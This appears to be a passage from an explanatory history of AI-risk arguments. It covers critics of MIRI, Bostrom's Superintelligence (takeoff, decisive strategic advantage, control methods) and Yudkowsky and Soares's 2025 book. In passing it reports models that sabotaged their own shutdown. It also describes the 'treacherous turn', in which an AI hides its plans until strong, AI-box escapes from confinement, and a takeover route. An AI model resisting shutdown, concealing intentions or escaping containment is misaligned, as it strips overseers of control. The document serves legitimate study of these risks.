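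This is a good answer if the machine keeps its goal separate from its beliefs. Loosemore did not expect a successful AI to work that way. He favoured designs in which a very large number of weak constraints act together, so that no single goal statement could override the rest of the machine's knowledge.

Yudkowsky's own design of 2001, which treated goals as guesses about what people really want, would also have avoided the dopamine drip. Both men could therefore imagine a machine that corrects a badly worded goal, but Loosemore thought that any AI good enough to be dangerous would do this, whereas Yudkowsky thought that somebody would have to design it to. Later language models are partial evidence for Loosemore's view, because they usually understand what people mean by an ordinary request. But a model that understands a request may still not obey it, and some of the models that Palisade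 Research tested sabotaged their own shutdown.

### What the Institute revised

Karnofsky's essay had the clearest effect. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, accepted that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered in print. He quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to explain the debate with Hanson and found Yudkowsky's points "not clearly articulated at all", and said he knew the feeling. Muehlhauser's four-step version of the argument no longer required a sudden takeoff, and the exchange led to the Institute's first detailed answer to the idea of tool AI.

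Some of the changes concerned the organisation itself. Karnofsky had criticised it for spending most of its time on things other than AI research, and for losing about $118,000 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,000. Muehlhauser described new financial controls and said that some reforms had begun before Karnofsky's essay appeared. By October 2013 the Institute had become MIRI. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his own next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. MIRI was also running workshops on mathematical questions.

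Hanson's objections led Yudkowsky to state the question of self-improvement more precisely in 2013, but did not change his answer. Goertzel and Loosemore seem to have persuaded the Institute of very little, although replies to both clarified its view of human values.

The table shows how four of the critics treated the eight premises. "Accepted" means the critic agreed with a premise without arguing for it at length.

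| Premise | Hanson | Goertzel | Karnofsky | Loosemore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Accepted | Accepted: he was trying to build such a machine | Accepted in principle | Accepted |
| Explosion | Denied for a single project, though the whole economy might grow very fast | Left open | Doubted | Argued for |
| Power | Denied for a single project | Accepted as a possibility | Left open | Denied for a machine that misreads its goal so badly |
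| Goal independence | Absent | Left open | Doubted in practice: useful programs may have to behave well | Denied for any workable design |
| Convergent subgoals | Absent | Absent | Denied for tools | Absent |
| Value specification | Absent | Denied in part: nobody can define values exactly, but machines can learn them from experience | Argued for, more strongly than by the Institute | Denied: a superintelligence would understand what people meant |
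| Containment | Absent | Absent | Denied for tools, which would not try to escape | Absent |
| Competition | Absent: rivals mattered to him because they limit any one project's lead | Asserted: humanity will not choose to stop | Left open: a race would call for security measures | Absent |

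## What Bostrom's 2014 book took from the earlier versions

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* during these debates, with help from several participants. He thanked Chalmers, Drexler, Hanson, Salamon, Shulman, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, among others, for extensive discussions, and Muehlhauser for detailed comments. More than forty pages of endnotes show where he got most of his arguments. He wrote in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote, "I don't know which ones."

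### Routes to superintelligence

Vinge had named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom added a fifth, copying human brains into computers, which he called whole brain emulation. For ordinary AI, he drew on Turing's idea of teaching a machine as one teaches a child, the argument from evolution that Moravec and Chalmers had used, and Yudkowsky's seed AI.

Bostrom's most original pages on this subject are about making people more intelligent. He and Shulman had estimated how much parents could raise a child's intelligence by choosing among embryos. If the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the best of ten will on average be about 12 points above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 19. Good had mentioned specially bred people in 1962 but gave no figures. Bostrom thought machines had far more potential, partly because children take so long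 to grow up.

Bostrom also revised Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity. Vinge's weak kind, a mind like ours that runs faster, became "speed superintelligence", and his strong kind is close to what Bostrom called "quality superintelligence". Bostrom added a collective kind, made up of many smaller minds. In 1998 he had said that companies and the scientific community were not superintelligent. He still thought so in 2014, but allowed that a large enough improvement in how minds work together could produce a superintelligence.

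### The takeoff formula

Bostrom called the change from human-level machines to superintelligence the "takeoff". A slow one would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expected a fast or moderate one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of this chapter, includes his formula for the speed:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

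Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine. It comes from the machine itself, the project that built it and the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve.

Bostrom's book expresses the rate of progress as a fraction, with effort on top and difficulty on the bottom. Good's argument concerns effort, since a more intelligent machine puts more skilled effort into the next improvement, while the critics who expected diminishing returns were talking about difficulty. Progress speeds up whenever effort grows by a larger proportion than difficulty does.

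In an invented example, a machine does all the work of improving itself. Its intelligence and the difficulty of improving it both start at 1, and its effort always equals its intelligence.

| As intelligence rises, difficulty... | Intelligence after 2 years | After 5 years | Earlier argument that it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | Infinite after 1 year | | Chalmers's designers, who run on the ever faster computers they design |
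| Stays the same | 7.4 | 148 | Chalmers's proportionality thesis |
| Rises in proportion | 3 | 6 | Good's steps with no acceleration |
| Rises with its square | 2.2 | 3.3 | The critics' diminishing returns |

The formula does not determine which row is right. Bostrom's reasons for expecting low difficulty around the human level were mostly old. He repeated Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small, and Vinge's point that good enough hardware might exist before the software. He added that effort would probably rise in two stages, first as people invested more in a project once it looked promising, and later as the machine did most of the work of improving itself.

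Some readers objected that intelligence is not a single number. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI's reply to a review of the book, points out that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only". In one of his cases, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, though he noted that physical limits would make improvement harder before then.

Bostrom gave less weight to Hanson's figures on economic history, because he thought there were stronger reasons to expect a revolution in machine intelligence.

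### Decisive strategic advantage

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" if it was large enough for the project to dominate the world completely. The project could then form a singleton, the unified world order he had described in 2002.

Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far ahead of its rivals depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. To estimate the gap, he listed past technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, in which the next country was often a few months to a few years behind. If a rival is one year behind and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes 51 weeks before the rival starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the rival is never far behind. He therefore accepted Hanson's conclusion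 for slow takeoffs and Yudkowsky's for fast ones. He also agreed with Hanson that secrets leak, and noted that a seed AI might be especially easy to steal because it is only software.

A project with such an advantage might not use it. The United States did not conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might show less restraint, because it might not share people's aversion to risk or have to worry about divisions on its own side.

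Bostrom also gave the power premise more structure by replacing general intelligence with six abilities that would matter in a struggle for control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. A machine that was superhuman at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the others. His example of a takeover, in which a machine orders DNA by mail to make its first tools, comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. In a note, Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might make slower progress in such fields if it had to wait for physical experiments.

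### The default outcome

Bostrom's chapter on goals repeats the two theses of his 2012 paper, which built on Omohundro's work. In the next chapter, he combines them with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to argue that an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom gave the name "treacherous turn" to an older worry, that a machine might behave well while it is weak and attack once it is strong. This was a problem for anyone who, like Goertzel, hoped to learn whether AIs were safe by watching early ones. Bostrom added that there must be a moment when the machine first realises that it should hide its plans. It cannot have hidden that thought in advance, so he suggested keeping an unerasable record of everything it does.

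He also sorted the ways a badly chosen goal can lead to disaster:

| Bostrom's name | What happens | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Perverse instantiation | The machine satisfies the words of its goal in a way its makers did not want | Wiener's monkey's paw |
| Infrastructure profusion | It turns everything in reach into equipment for its goal | The calculator of 2002 and the paperclips of 2003 |
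| Mind crime | It harms conscious beings that it simulates inside its own computations | Yudkowsky's worry in 2004 about conscious predictions |

In 2014 Bostrom credited the idea behind the calculator to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

### Methods of control

Earlier writers had proposed individual safeguards, but Bostrom compared them systematically. He separated methods that limit what a machine can do from those that shape its goals.

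The first group includes confinement, which Drexler had favoured and Vinge had rejected. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's role-playing experiments, in which the "AI" had by then escaped three times out of five. A machine might also have ways out its owners had not thought of. In 1975, for example, a programmer made a computer with no loudspeaker play music by running a program that caused electrical interference on a nearby radio.

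Another method in this group is to offer the machine rewards for cooperating. Bostrom suggested an unusual version, in which the machine behaves well because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that whoever runs the simulation will reward it.

The second group includes fixed rules like Asimov's, deliberately modest goals, and enhancing a mind that already has decent motives, which Vinge and Chalmers had discussed. Bostrom advised designers who combined several safeguards to build each one as if it were the only one, because flawed safeguards can still fail when combined.

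### His answer to Karnofsky

Bostrom gave tool AI its own section and cited Karnofsky's essay. Karnofsky had said that ordinary software gives advice without having goals. Bostrom replied that ordinary software is safe largely because it can't do much. The exceptions he knew of were programs connected to something dangerous, such as the warning systems that falsely reported nuclear attacks in 1979 and 1983.

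To solve a problem that people can't, a useful tool would have to search a vast number of answers for one that passes a formal test. Bostrom saw two dangers in this. The answer might pass the test in a way nobody intended, and a sufficiently advanced search might need to plan its own work. That plan could include getting more computers, and the tool would then be starting to act like an agent.

He illustrated the first danger with an experiment in which researchers used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits instead worked as a radio receiver and picked up a signal from nearby computers.

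Karnofsky had relied on people to check a tool's answers. Bostrom accepted that a user might spot a flaw, and considered building a second tool to explain the first one's answers. But a tool able to explain any answer would have to be superintelligent itself, so people would need to trust that tool instead. He concluded that it might be better to build an agent on purpose than to have one develop unexpectedly inside a search program.

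This differs from Yudkowsky's reply of 2012, which was mainly about how hard it is to define a good explanation.

### Choosing the values

Bostrom separated the question of how to get any chosen values into a machine from the question of which values to choose. Earlier writers had often treated the two together.

On the first, Bostrom seemed most interested in "value learning", which he developed from a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey and from Yudkowsky's idea of treating goals as guesses. The machine gives a probability to each of several descriptions of what people want, then chooses the action with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose it is 75% sure of one description and 25% sure of another. A bold action scores 10 on the first and −50 on the second, for an average of −5. A cautious action scores 6 on both, so the machine chooses it.

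He also suggested building an AI to do whatever it thinks superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would tell it to do. This was his own idea, and he called it half-baked. He added in a note that it would fail if every civilisation tried it.

On the second question, he cited a survey of professional philosophers in which no major theory of ethics had the support of more than 26%, so anyone who programmed one of them into a machine would probably be choosing a theory that most experts reject. Like Yudkowsky, he preferred to have the machine work out the answer, and he explained coherent extrapolated volition at length. He also described two alternatives, in which the machine could do whatever is morally right, or do what humanity's extrapolated volition prefers among the morally permissible actions. It might also shut itself down if it concluded that there are no moral truths, or that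 building it had been wrong.

### What he left out or demoted

Bostrom called Vinge's essay "seminal" but avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses. He also did not accept that superhuman minds are unpredictable. He argued that people could predict something about a machine's behaviour from the goals its designers had successfully given it, from the human mind it was copied from, or from the subgoals that most agents share.

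Bostrom used Moravec's arguments about hardware and evolution, and his account of machines driving down wages. He calculated that a pension of $90,000 a year for 7 billion people would cost ten times the world's output in 2014, though only about 3% of world output after two more centuries of growth at the rate of the last one. But he did not welcome machine successors as Moravec did. He thought competition might produce an advanced economy with no conscious beings in it, which is close to the objection Leslie had made in 1996.

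The book has no section on de Garis's war between those who want superhuman machines and those who want to stop them. Bostrom mentioned war between countries racing to build a superintelligence, but was more interested in how a race affects safety. With help from Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, another Oxford colleague, he modelled teams that can each move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the more the teams know about one another's progress, the greater the average risk. He hoped early agreements could reduce the pressure to race, such as a promise by companies to share any profits above a trillion dollars a year with all of humanity.

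Bostrom quoted Good's famous paragraph with the proviso about docility, but without the sentence about human survival depending on the machine. A weaker form of that claim remains in his chapter on strategy, which repeats, with some reservations, his earlier case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He also noted that people who care only about those now alive have a reason to hurry. If 1% of the people now alive die each year, getting superintelligence a year sooner might, on that view, justify raising the risk of extinction from 20% to 21%. His own main priority was to reduce existential risk, taking future generations into account as well.

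### How later writers described the lineage

In *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky treats the book mainly as an introduction to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others have tried to work out which assumptions the book's argument requires.

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Adamczewski identified three features of the book's argument: a focus on alignment, the assumption that one system's abilities will jump suddenly, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. In his account, the assumption of a sudden jump supports the ideas of decisive strategic advantage and the treacherous turn, as well as the claim that people cannot solve the problem by trial and error. He did this work at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed.

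Adamczewski then described how later arguments dropped some of these features. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the focus on alignment but dropped the jump, arguing that badly aligned AIs could gradually push human values aside as they spread through the economy. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or the erosion of values by competition. He found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed.

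Before Bostrom's book, Joy had already warned about misuse and Vinge about a military race, and Moravec had described how competition would change what machines value. The shift toward these concerns was therefore partly a return to ideas that Bostrom had moved to the later chapters.

Other writers drew similar distinctions. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. Its author had thought they were parts of a single idea until a conference that year. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed Garfinkel, a researcher who questioned the "brain in a box" picture, in which AI changes little until a single very capable system appears.

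In September 2025 Yudkowsky returned to a version of the argument with a single conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, a much more confident claim than Bostrom's. They kept most of his premises but changed three considerably.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument no longer depended on an intelligence explosion, since a machine might become dangerous without one. They also thought the problem with values arose at an earlier stage. Bostrom had asked how to state the right goal, but they thought companies could not reliably give an AI any particular goal, because training shapes its behaviour without revealing what goals it has. They compared this with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced people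 who invented calorie-free sweeteners. They also thought governments could stop the race to build superintelligence by treaty and should do so at once.

| Premise | Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for: there are several routes, and one is enough | Argued for |
| Explosion | Argued for, with the takeoff formula | Asserted as a possibility that the conclusion does not need |
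| Power | Argued for: six abilities that reinforce one another | Argued for, partly through a story about an AI that escapes |
| Goal independence | Argued for | Argued for: training produces strange preferences |
| Convergent subgoals | Argued for | Argued for: most goals leave no use for people |
| Value specification | Argued for | Argued for in another form: nobody can reliably instil a chosen goal |
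| Containment | Argued for | Argued for: safeguards that work on weak AIs may fail the first time they matter |
| Competition | Argued for, though early cooperation might help | Denied: rivalry is strong, but a treaty could stop the work |
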